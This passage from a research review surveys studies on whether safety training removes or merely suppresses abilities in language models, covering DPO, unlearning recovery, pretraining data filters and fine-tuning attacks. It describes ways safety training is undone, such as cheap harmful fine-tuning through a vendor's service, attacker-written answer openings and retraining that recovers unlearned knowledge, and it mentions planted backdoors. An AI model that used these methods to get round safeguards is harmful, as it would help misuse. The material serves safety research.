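Jain and colleagues had found the change concentrated in a few neurons, but Lee and colleagues found it spread across the network. They suspect the difference comes from the part of DPO that keeps the model close to a frozen copy of its starting point. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit and can make larger changes in one place. If Lee and colleagues are right, DPO tends to leave unwanted abilities intact because deleting one would move the model further from the frozen copy than bypassing it does.

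DPO can suppress the insults a model learned from documents that a harm filter missed, without removing the model's ability to write them. Li and colleagues' 4chan experiments started from findings like this.

### The pull of the larger dataset

Another explanation concerns the amount of training data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that gives the next token a probability of *p* can encode it in −log₂ *p* bits. This code length is the training loss in different units, so training a model on several datasets amounts to compressing them together.

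A model has a limited number of parameters, so it can't compress all its training data perfectly, and fitting the largest dataset saves the most bits. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that invests in its big city before its villages, where pretraining text is the city and the much smaller post-training data is a village.

They turn this into a theorem about three datasets: pretraining text *D*₁, post-training data *D*₂ and a small amount of later fine-tuning data *D*₃. Let *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ be normalized measures of how well the model compresses the first two, let *l* = |*D*₃| / |*D*₂| be the relative size of the later data, and let *k* = |*D*₁| / |*D*₂|. Then

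d*γ*₂/d*l* = Θ(*k* · d*γ*₁/d*l*),

where Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". If pretraining used 500 billion tokens and post-training 500 million, *k* is 1,000. Later training then disturbs the model's fit to the post-training data on the order of a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues call the tendency to return to pretraining behavior elasticity, because two connected springs behave similarly: the softer one stretches more under the same pull.

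The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It treats the model as compressing all three datasets at once, although developers train on them in sequence. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as the main theoretical limitation. The formula is therefore better read as a reason to expect a pull toward pretraining than as an estimate of its strength.

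The team looked for this pull in two experiments. In one, it fine-tuned models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved copies at three stages. It then trained later copies to imitate earlier ones and earlier copies to imitate later ones. Training toward an earlier stage produced a lower training loss than training toward a later one in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. The result fits a pull toward pretraining, but it may also be easier to return a model to a state it has recently left than to move it to a new one.

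The other experiment is closer to a developer's situation. Ji and colleagues trained models to write safe answers, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then fine-tuned them on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and then negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples behaved better at first but worse after the unsafe or negative ones. In both tasks, performance fell quickly and then leveled off, which they read as a quick return to pretraining behavior.

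They repeated the experiment with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and with copies of a small model saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models that had seen more pretraining text. If the trend continues, adding pretraining data would make post-training easier to undo. But the test covered a narrow range of pretraining amounts, and its largest model is small by current standards.

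Not every later finding fits the size argument. The Geodesic models did not drift back toward their pretraining behavior during benign fine-tuning, although the Geodesic team used unrelated data, whereas Ji and colleagues used bad examples that were the direct opposite of the good ones. The size argument also implies that later training should dislodge what a model learned from a few thousand missed harmful documents about as easily as it dislodges post-training, since those documents are a small dataset too. But the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted faded only slowly under clean pretraining, so dataset size can't be all that matters.

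Ji and colleagues list cleaner pretraining data as one way to make a model's final behavior easier to shape, but consider it expensive. Their reasoning supports strictly filtering text that teaches dispositions common on the web, because those dispositions would otherwise appear in the most training text.

### How little fine-tuning it takes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, had already shown how easily fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken safety training. They fine-tuned the post-trained Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular datasets of harmless instructions, for one pass through each. The table shows the percentage of 330 harmful requests that each model then answered harmfully. It also includes ordinary fine-tuning runs from the 2024 study of shallow alignment, which used the same kind of test.

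| Harmless training data | Model | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, general instructions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 31.8 | 2023 |
| Dolly, general instructions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5 | 23.9 | 2023 |
| Alpaca | Llama 2 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 2023 |
| Dolly | Llama 2 | 0.6 | 12.1 | 2023 |
| Instructions about images | Llama 2 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 2023 |
| Conversation summaries | Llama 2 | 1.5 | 23.4 | 2024 |
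| Database queries | Llama 2 | 1.5 | 15.4 | 2024 |
| School math | Llama 2 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2024 |
| Conversation summaries | Gemma | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2024 |
| School math | Gemma | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2024 |

The damage varies a lot. Gemma lost almost nothing, and the math problems that raised the attack success rate of Maini and colleagues' models to about 40 percent barely affected Llama 2. Meta's safety training was probably more extensive than what a research team gives a model of 1.7 billion parameters, which may explain the difference. Even in the worst cases in the table, the models refused more than two thirds of the requests.

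Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) generally reduced safety more, while more passes through the data did not necessarily reduce it further. In both models, refusals weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other requests, perhaps because the original safety training had covered those subjects less.

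Mixing safety examples into the harmless data recovered only some of the lost safety. Adding 250 such examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, which was still about four times the rate before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 didn't lower it further (22.1 percent).

Qi and colleagues propose two explanations. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or training it to be helpful may work against refusing. Shallow alignment makes both more plausible, because if a refusal depends on the first few tokens, training a model to start every answer helpfully changes those tokens.

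### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

A model that refuses to share a hazardous manual's contents still contains them, so researchers have developed unlearning methods, which are meant to delete specific knowledge after training. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether these methods delete it in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They count a fact as removed only if the model's parameters would look the same had the fact been different. For example, after a model unlearns the year the World Health Organization was founded, its parameters should look the same as if that year had been 1949 instead of 1948.

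That is impossible to check directly, so they designed a test around facts that don't help to predict each other. They used unlearning to suppress a whole set of facts, fine-tuned the model on four fifths of them, and asked about the remaining fifth. Training on the year of one historical event teaches nothing about the year of another. If the model's answers to the remaining questions improve, the knowledge must still have been in the parameters. They measured

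recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. One raises the model's loss on the facts to be unlearned while keeping it low on other text, another scrambles the model's internal activations on harmful prompts, and the third trains the model on wrong answers. The facts covered the years of 20th-century events, school and university subjects, and weapons-related knowledge, all of which the original model had learned in pretraining. After unlearning, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others.

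The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method and subject, with unlearning mild enough to leave the model's other abilities almost intact. Accuracy had usually dropped a lot after unlearning, so a developer who only asked the model questions would have thought the facts were gone. Much stronger unlearning on the historical years badly damaged the model's other knowledge and still didn't prevent recovery.

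Results differed for facts the model had learned late. The researchers fine-tuned the model on invented birth years and then unlearned them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35 percent, which can mean that almost nothing came back, since guessing alone gets some multiple-choice questions right. Scrambling the activations was again the exception, with a high recovery rate.

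Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove, but they tested only one set of late-learned facts. If they are right, knowledge from a harmful manual that the filter missed would be hard to remove because the model learned it in pretraining. Knowledge that the filter wrongly removed and a developer restored through fine-tuning would be easier to lose again.

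The test can miss knowledge that is still in the model, because a method might hide each fact separately, so that uncovering some doesn't uncover the rest. The researchers tried to build such a case by fine-tuning a model on birth dates, then training only the later layers to hide some of them. Accuracy on the hidden dates fell from 98 to 35 percent, but retraining quickly brought it back to 83 percent. The researchers don't claim that every developer needs to actually remove knowledge.

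Many unlearning methods still rely on the kind of question test that misled the developer in this example. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning in AI agents, methods that change a model's parameters are based on the assumption that its answers to test questions are enough to show what it still knows. Methods that only intervene while the model is running may hide the output without removing the knowledge.

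### Where covering a behavior may be enough

If a company keeps a model's parameters on its own servers, users can't delete neurons, strengthen the components that trigger toxic output, or retrain the model on forbidden facts. Hiding a behavior without removing it may then be enough. Qi and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that safety training may work when users can only send prompts, and Deeb and Roger write that safety may only require making information hard enough to access.

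However, some prompts can still exploit the weak spots. Some companies let customers write the beginning of the model's answer, which helps control its format but also lets customers choose the first tokens, which shallow alignment depends on. Anthropic offered this for its Claude models when Qi and colleagues published their 2024 study. Recovery training reduced this weakness in their experiment, so developers have a remedy that doesn't depend on removing knowledge.

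Fine-tuning services are a bigger gap. OpenAI never released GPT-3.5 Turbo's parameters, but customers could upload training examples. In 2023, Qi and colleagues raised the model's share of harmful answers from 1.8 to 88.8 percent by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. OpenAI's checks on uploaded data did not stop those examples. No content check could have caught the harmless datasets, because they contained nothing harmful. A company that sells fine-tuning therefore has to protect the model during training, for example by limiting changes to the first tokens, and test it again afterward.

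The developer can also monitor the model's internal state. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the model's activations at those tokens. A simple classifier could use these activations to separate harmful from harmless answers, and the separation became clearer as the answer got longer. The answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. A post-trained model's activations can therefore indicate that its answer is harmful even while the model continues it. The developer can check for this signal and act on it on its own servers, but someone running a published copy of the model can skip the check.

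### Whether newer training reaches deeper

Developers have changed post-training since these studies of Llama 2 and GPT-2. Some now train models to reason about written safety rules before they answer, and reinforcement learning runs have become much longer. Such training might change more than the first few tokens of a response.

Preference training can be made to affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) ran DPO in stages and measured how strongly it suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. In all three models tested, total suppression was about three times as large as with standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, where shallow alignment has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The models also held up better when someone else had written the start of the answer. This supports the view that shallowness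 is a flaw of common training recipes and not of post-training in general. But suppressing more of an unsafe answer is not the same as removing harmful knowledge, and the recovery-trained Llama model shows that a model can resist harmful openings and still give way to adversarial fine-tuning.

The case for longer reinforcement learning is weaker. Qi and colleagues' explanation of shallow alignment applies to long runs too. If every answer the model samples opens with a refusal, more sampling produces no half-finished harmful answers to correct. They mention the link to exploration, which means making a model try unusual responses during reinforcement learning, but leave it for later work. Longer training would help if it included half-finished harmful answers.

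Reasoning for several hundred tokens before answering could give a model many more chances to change course. The evidence from reasoning models is mixed. Reinforcement learning changed which crew Baines and colleagues' model chose but left its knowledge of the charter intact, much as a wrapper would. OpenAI's models, however, improved on most chat tests without any safety data. Neither experiment examined what had changed inside the model, and the studies of wrappers, toxic switches and elasticity did not include models trained to reason about rules.

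### From small networks to current models

Jain and colleagues' experiments with counting networks show that a wrapper can form and can go undetected in an ordinary test. The researchers knew exactly what each network could do, so they could tell a hidden ability from a deleted one, which nobody can do with certainty in a large model. But because the networks are so simple, they provide limited evidence about how often this happens in other models. Jain and colleagues say such experiments are meant to form concrete hypotheses, not to explain why large language models work as they do.

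The language-model studies support parts of the hypothesis in larger models. GPT-2, which had learned from real web text, had a detour where the counting networks had a wrapper. But Lee and colleagues studied only one behavior, after one round of DPO, in a model too weak to serve as an assistant. Toxic words may also be an unusually easy case, because single vectors can promote them. An ability such as planning an attack probably depends on many parts of a network at once, and DPO might affect it differently.

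Observations of behavior cover models closer to those in real use than these internal observations do. Shallow alignment appeared in publicly released models, and fine-tuning weakened safety in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial product. Unlearned facts were recovered in a model with 8 billion parameters, pretrained and used like many others. These results show directly that suppression was reversible in those models, whatever the mechanism, but not that the same amount of fine-tuning would undo the safety training of a current leading model, which is much larger and has gone through different post-training.

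Post-training could become either less or more effective as models grow. In Ji and colleagues' tests, larger models returned faster to pretraining behavior, and in Hu and colleagues' experiment, larger models kept more of a planted command through clean post-training. Both trends suggest that suppression gets harder with size, but the largest models tested had only 7 billion and 4 billion parameters, respectively. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, including examples of recovery, so careful post-training might work better on them.

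## Experiments that filter out knowledge and try to teach it back

Unlearning left most facts inside the models that Deeb and Roger tested, so retraining on some of the facts brought back the rest. A model that never trained on the facts has to learn them from scratch. The amount of text this takes is the most direct estimate of how hard it is to repair over-removal.

Most such estimates come from tests of tamper resistance. Researchers fine-tune a filtered model on the kind of text the filter removed and measure how much fine-tuning it needs to match a model trained in the same way on unfiltered data. The amount an attacker would need to restore the removed knowledge is also the amount a developer would need to repair over-removal.

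But a failed attack doesn't prove that a repair would fail, because attackers usually lack good text about the subject, while a developer can keep everything its filter removed. However, an attacker may need only one procedure, and the developer wants to restore a whole field without damaging the model's other abilities.

### A filter set to remove too much

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues subjected filtered models to more fine-tuning than any earlier attack of this kind that they could find. They used a language model to compile a word list for flagging documents from 15,231 papers on weapons-relevant biology. On a test collection, the list caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but 42 to 56 percent of the documents it flagged were harmless.

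The share of harmless documents among those removed was probably much higher for the web data than for the test collection, because more than a third of the test collection was relevant text, which is far rarer on the web. When the team used the classifier that can check flagged documents and removed only those it scored above 0.5, the share of pretraining documents removed fell from 8.42 to 0.94 percent. If the classifier was right, roughly eight in nine of the documents that the word list removed were harmless.

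The filter made odd mistakes even with a second check by the classifier at a much stricter threshold. The documents it removed from the midtraining data included a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying.

The team trained four filtered models and one matching unfiltered model, each on 550 billion tokens. Each filtered model went through its smaller dataset slightly more than once, so a lack of text can't explain any difference. To measure what the models had lost, the team used questions about harmless knowledge that a weapons maker would also need. One question was which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Gene therapy researchers need to know this too, so the test also measures the loss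 of knowledge a developer might want to keep.

The table shows accuracy in percent. For the ranking test, the researchers scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, and took the most probable one as the model's answer. Random guessing scores about 25 percent on either test. The general average covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, ranking | MMLU | General average |
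|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

On the ranking test, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Average scores on general tests hardly changed, and three of the four filtered models scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one. Those small gains are probably noise, because one filtered model was also seven points more accurate at predicting the last word of a passage, which a biology filter would not explain.

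In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues write that they were surprised that removing so much harmless text mattered so little, and that this made them worry more about filtering too little than too much. But as with the Geodesic team's filter, the average MMLU score is a poor measure of knowledge in the subject the filter targeted, because only two of MMLU's 57 subjects, virology and medical genetics, overlap closely with it.

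The table also includes a small, unplanned test of late repair. Two models used the classifier in midtraining, which let back in many of the science documents that the word list would have removed. They scored 44.8 and 43.9 on MMLU, while the two that used only the word list in midtraining both scored 43.2. Using the classifier in pretraining as well did not raise the score. Harmless text may therefore help most when the model reads it late in training, at least on exam questions, and the third row suggests that a developer can return it without returning the weapons-related knowledge. This evidence is weak, because there was only one run per model and the gaps are about a point.

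### What 305 million tokens brought back

For the attack, the team fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about weapons-relevant biology. Two passes through the papers, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps, took 17 hours on two processors. The team ran the attack four times on each model, twice adjusting all the parameters and twice adjusting only a small set of added ones. The filtered models improved but still performed noticeably worse than the otherwise identical unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, all added after pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

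The conditions favored the attack. The models trained on a collection that included the papers experts had used to write the test questions. The target score was also low. The twin got 43 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, while Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters and much more training, got 65 percent. Even so, 10,000 training steps did not close the gap of eight or nine points with the twin.

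Part of the improvement may not have come from new knowledge. In another experiment, the researchers had a language model rewrite the papers to include false facts and added the results to midtraining, hoping to make the filtered models harder to retrain, but scores often rose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers still taught the models the vocabulary of biology, which helps with guessing. Real papers would teach the vocabulary too, so the models may have learned fewer facts from 305 million tokens than their scores suggest.

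Ordinary exam practice restored even less. The team fine-tuned the twin and a filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the word list flagged. Both gained about two points on the biology test, so the gap stayed the same. This kind of post-training can teach a model how to take a test but can't supply facts that are missing from the questions.

The attack used very little text compared with what the filter removed. Its 305 million tokens are about 0.06 percent of the 550 billion in the training run. The pretraining data held 409.9 million documents and 500 billion tokens, or about 1,220 tokens per document. The word list removed about 34.5 million of these documents. If the removed documents were of average length, they contained about 42 billion tokens, and the attack's total was 0.7 percent of that. The attack went through the papers twice, so its distinct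 text was only about half that share.

The share somewhat overstates the difference, because the papers were better teaching material than the average removed page. Millions of news stories about the pandemic would not raise the virology score. Still, O'Brien and colleagues tested a repair with a small amount of excellent text, and a developer could also try a large amount of text of mixed quality.

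A developer who kept the removed documents could resume pretraining on all 42 billion tokens of them. At the speed the team reports, that would take its 128 processors about nine hours, compared with five days for the full run. It would cost less than $3,000, based on the Geodesic team's price of about $35,000 for a full run of the same size. That is far more than the cost of any fine-tuning run in these experiments.

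The developer would have other advantages. It could start from a copy of the model saved before midtraining and make larger adjustments per step (the attack's learning rate was one-fifteenth of the highest rate in pretraining). It could also rescore the removed documents with a better classifier and return only the harmless ones, which it needs to repair over-removal but which are no use to an attacker.

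Attackers would struggle to get comparable material. O'Brien and colleagues note that the collection of papers and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect good data, more than computing power, to become the main bottleneck for an attacker. They don't expect a filter to withstand unlimited good text. Their result is strong evidence that a small team with a few thousand papers can't fully restore what a filter removed, but much weaker evidence about what a developer with the original data could restore.

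### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

The same experiment compares filtering with circuit breaking, the post-training method that stopped working after fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles. Circuit breaking trains the model to keep its internal activations close to the original ones on harmless text. On text the developer wants to block, it pushes the activations until they are at right angles to the original ones, so that later layers can no longer use them. To make these changes, the team added small sets of parameters at six of the model's 32 layers and left the original parameters unchanged.

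Without tampering, the unfiltered twin scored lower on the multiple-choice test after circuit breaking than the filtered model did, although filtering worked slightly better on the ranking test. Fine-tuning on the biology papers returned the circuit-broken model to the level of the untreated twin after only a small part of the attack. Fine-tuning also defeated a version of circuit breaking that trains the model against deliberate disturbances of its activations.

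Both treatments started from the same data and architecture, so this is the cleanest available comparison between a model that learned the knowledge and then had it suppressed and one that mostly never learned it. Further training has to teach the second model the missing knowledge, but only has to uncover what the first already learned.

A developer can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt, without any training. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered twin when it was in the prompt. Filtering had removed the facts, but the models could still find the answer in a technical passage.

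For someone worried about misuse, this is a weakness. Circuit breaking addresses it, because a circuit-broken model fails even when given the answer. But filtering and circuit breaking, alone or combined, did not withstand fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

The same weakness gives developers an easy way to make up for over-removed knowledge. A company that runs the model on its own servers could connect it to a library of virology papers, and the team suggests offering such a library only to trusted users. However, the test was easy, because each abstract contained the answer and the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had read it. Finding the right paper among thousands, or combining ten of them to plan an experiment, depends more on background knowledge, which the filter removed. The loss of that knowledge may also explain the filtered models' small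 remaining deficit, since the best answers probably draw on both memory and the prompt.

### Removing medicine token by token

Rathi and Radford measured the loss of knowledge in a different way, as wasted computation. They pretrained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and removed medicine, either as whole documents or as single tokens. Then they asked how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical articles equally well:

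slowdown = *C* / *C*′,

where *C* is the computation spent on the filtered model and *C*′ is what an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. For their largest models, the slowdown was about 7,000 when they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder and about 30 when they removed whole documents.

These ratios can be converted to model sizes. The team scaled the amount of training text with the size of the model, so computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, had about as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered one with roughly 22 million. The document-filtered model matched an unfiltered one with about 330 million.

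Document filtering did worse because medicine was spread thinly across the data. The team's token classifier found medical tokens in about 77 percent of documents, but the document classifier removed only 18 percent, so most pages with a stray sentence about a disease stayed in. Document filtering also removed a lot of unrelated text, since about half the tokens in the documents it removed had nothing to do with medicine.

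Slowdowns grew with model size for both methods, so a larger model loses more of its potential knowledge to the same filter. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored close to guessing. In conversation they produced fluent nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Scores on general science and the humanities were about the same as without filtering, though token filtering lowered biology scores slightly.

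To test how well the loss of knowledge lasts, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They did the same with an unfiltered model whose medical knowledge they had suppressed with an unlearning method that scrambles its activations. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the unlearned one. A model that could read medical tokens in pretraining but didn't learn to predict them needed three times as many, and a model trained with the placeholder needed 13 times as many.

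The result for whole documents seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which models pretrained without the filtered documents resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by any method applied after pretraining. One likely reason is that the word list in *Deep Ignorance* caught nearly all the biology text it targeted, though with many false alarms, while the medical filter missed a lot of medicine and left its models less to relearn. The measurements also differ, since Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, compared losses on medical articles instead of answers to exam questions.

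The team also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of the computation spent on pretraining. This trend was steepest for the unlearned models but also held for the filtered ones. If it continues, filtering will remove relatively more knowledge from larger models, and restoring that knowledge will take relatively less computation. Nobody has tested this above 1.8 billion parameters, and the team warns that very capable models might learn a subject from the few passages that the filter misses.

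They expect that a developer could train removed text back in with reasonable efficiency, based on an experiment that delayed the filter. Starting it 40 percent of the way through pretraining, instead of at the beginning, made it about ten times less effective. They conclude that filtering has most of its effect early in pretraining, so a developer could return the removed text later with modest resources, while an attacker would still need substantial resources.

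The experiment doesn't directly test whether later training can restore filtered knowledge, because its models learned from medical text early in pretraining rather than late, as they would in a repair. It does show that medical knowledge from the first 40 percent of pretraining survived the remaining 60 percent, during which the model learned nothing more from medical tokens. So if a filter misses a hazardous manual in the early data, more clean text afterward probably won't remove what the model learned from it.

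### Teaching a model to refuse what it doesn't know

A developer who has filtered out too much medical knowledge could at least train the model to decline medical questions it can't answer, which is better than inventing answers. This takes only a little post-training, but it doesn't restore any knowledge.

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse common health questions but answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. They repeated the training with three random seeds. The model with the placeholder refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and refused no more ordinary requests than before. The model that had read medical tokens without learning to predict them refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

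This result is surprising because, in the toxicity experiments, models trained on less abuse were worse at recognizing it. The team's explanation is that a model trained without medical tokens can recognize a medical question by its unfamiliar words, so refusing only requires it to separate what it has seen from what it hasn't. Abuse, by contrast, consists of familiar words in a hostile arrangement, which a model needs examples to learn.

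A follow-up test supports this. The filtered models were nearly as good as the unfiltered one at telling medical from non-medical text, but much worse at telling neurology text from infectious disease text. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all of medicine, but would have trouble getting it to refuse infectious disease questions while still discussing neurology. This is a serious limit on repairing over-removal, since the developer would usually want the model to refuse the dangerous part of a field and answer questions about the rest.

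### Errors in the labels

The quality of a filter's training labels limits how well it works. Rathi and Radford labeled single tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features that people can interpret, and trained a small classifier on those labels. Their best classifier still disagreed with the labels on 11 percent of tokens. When they flipped some of its decisions at random, filtering became less effective, and the first few added errors did the most damage.

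Using a stricter (lower) threshold partly made up for this. A poor classifier still gives medical text higher scores on average, so a strict threshold removes nearly all of the medicine and most, but not all, of the harmless text. With enough computation, a large model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. But every model trained with the strict filter was worse at predicting non-medical text than it would have been with a lenient one. Bad labels therefore lead to over-removal, and the developer needs additional training to compensate.

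This works best for harmless knowledge that many pages repeat. A large model can learn what a cell membrane does from the pages that remain, but it can't learn a fact that appears on only three pages if the filter removes all of them. The team's benchmarks cover broad subjects, so they would not detect such losses.

Labels don't need to be very detailed, though. Classifiers trained with one label per document, then used to judge single tokens, were only slightly worse than those trained with a label for each token. A large token classifier trained on a small classifier's labels, including its mistakes, did better than the small one, while a large document classifier did worse than the small one it learned from. A developer with rough labels can therefore reduce both kinds of mistakes by filtering tokens, up to a point.

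### Why knowledge might differ from dispositions

Filtering out biology knowledge made models harder to misuse, but training on only safe pages made Maini and colleagues' models easier to misuse after fine-tuning on math. To find out why the results differed, O'Brien and colleagues tested two of Maini's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one pretrained on unfiltered pages and the other on pages filtered for toxic and harmful text.

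The researchers attacked both models in several ways and had a language model grade the answers to 250 new harmful requests for willingness and accuracy. When the prompt began with answered harmful requests, the filtered model complied substantially more often than the unfiltered one. After fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant. Circuit breaking protected both models. The biology experiment had found nearly the opposite under fine-tuning, where the filter's protection lasted but circuit breaking's didn't.

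O'Brien and colleagues' explanation is that filtering works on knowledge but not on dispositions. Precise facts come from a small set of documents, and without those documents a model can't produce the facts, however willing it is. But a model can pick up a disposition from a few examples in the prompt, or piece it together from ordinary text. Li's and Maini's teams had suggested that a model must understand harm to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true only of dispositions.

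If they are right, the two halves of the claim apply to different material. Post-training can handle the rants that a filter misses, but it can't easily teach the virology that a filter removed.

The evidence for the hypothesis is limited because the biology models and the safe-page models differ in size, subject, filter and training data, and only the safe-page models had supervised fine-tuning as assistants. Any of these could contribute to the difference in results. A direct test would remove both a body of facts and a disposition from the same pretraining data, then attack the resulting model to try to recover each. None of the experiments here did that. The researchers also caution that results from models this small may not apply to leading ones.

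Filtering can also change a disposition, as the Geodesic team found when it removed text about AI systems.

How well filtering works may depend more on how widely the relevant text is spread than on whether it teaches knowledge or a disposition. Medicine is knowledge, but removing whole documents left much of it behind because medical sentences appear on most pages. The planted command in Hu and colleagues' agents was a disposition, but it came from a small, separate set of documents, and removing most of them would nearly have eliminated it. On this view, weapons-relevant biology, which few pages discuss, is easier to filter than rudeness, which appears everywhere. The two explanations usually predict the same thing, but they differ for common knowledge and rare dispositions, where the results so far better fit the explanation based on spread.

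### What developers report

Developers have published little about what their filters do. One exception is Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who pretrained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering reduced above-chance accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by 33 percent and preserved the model's useful abilities.

The phrase "against random guessing" makes the drop sound larger than it was. According to an unofficial summary of Chen and colleagues' work, the score fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. If guessing gets 25 percent, the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above it and the filtered model 5.8, a drop of 33 percent. On the same scale, the four filters in *Deep Ignorance* cut the multiple-choice score by 35 to 50 percent. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, called the two teams' results similar. Both show that a filter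 can remove a good part of a narrow body of knowledge with little loss of general ability. The 33 percent figure describes the model before any attempt to teach the knowledge back, so it isn't evidence about repair.

OpenAI also filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the model card. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) reports that the company has hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o as well. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that large companies could easily do such research but "are incredibly secretive", partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright.

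OpenAI ran its own fine-tuning attacks on gpt-oss to see how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. In principle this is the same experiment as the attack on the filtered biology models, but on a much more capable model. However, O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI did not report the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps, so nobody can use the result to estimate how much fine-tuning it takes to restore removed knowledge.

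The study also has no published comparison model trained on the same data without the filter. Only such a model could separate the possible explanations for a test result. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss does poorly on a biology test, the filter may have kept the facts from it, the model may be too weak, or the fine-tuning attack may have been too short. If it does well, the filter may have missed a great deal, or the fine-tuning may have replaced what the filter removed.

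By August 2025, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data in the documents that accompany their models. O'Brien and colleagues write that none of those documents gives precise details of what the company removed, how much it removed, or how it judged the result. Training a twin of a research model with 6.9 billion parameters costs tens of thousands of dollars, while training a twin of a leading commercial model would mean paying for its pretraining twice.

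## Teaching a model new facts after pretraining

Developers often need to teach a finished model facts it has never read, such as the contents of a company's own documents. Experiments on this weren't designed to study harm filters, but they also test whether post-training can restore filtered knowledge, because a fact that a filter removed everywhere is also new to the model. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches new facts slowly and damages old ones. Longer training on many versions of the same text works much better, but it takes far more data.

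### New facts in supervised fine-tuning

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, on short factual questions such as "What is the capital of Toledo District?" The answers came from Wikidata, a public database.

Before training, the researchers sorted the facts by how well the model already knew them. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four other questions and answers as examples. For each prompt, they recorded one answer generated by always choosing the most probable next token and 16 more generated with some randomness.

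| Category | Result of the test | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The top answer was right with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | The top answer was right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | The top answer was never right, but some random ones were | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer was right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,142 questions each, varying only the share of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it answered every training question correctly. So ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model facts it lacked, although the experiment doesn't show whether the model could use them outside those questions.

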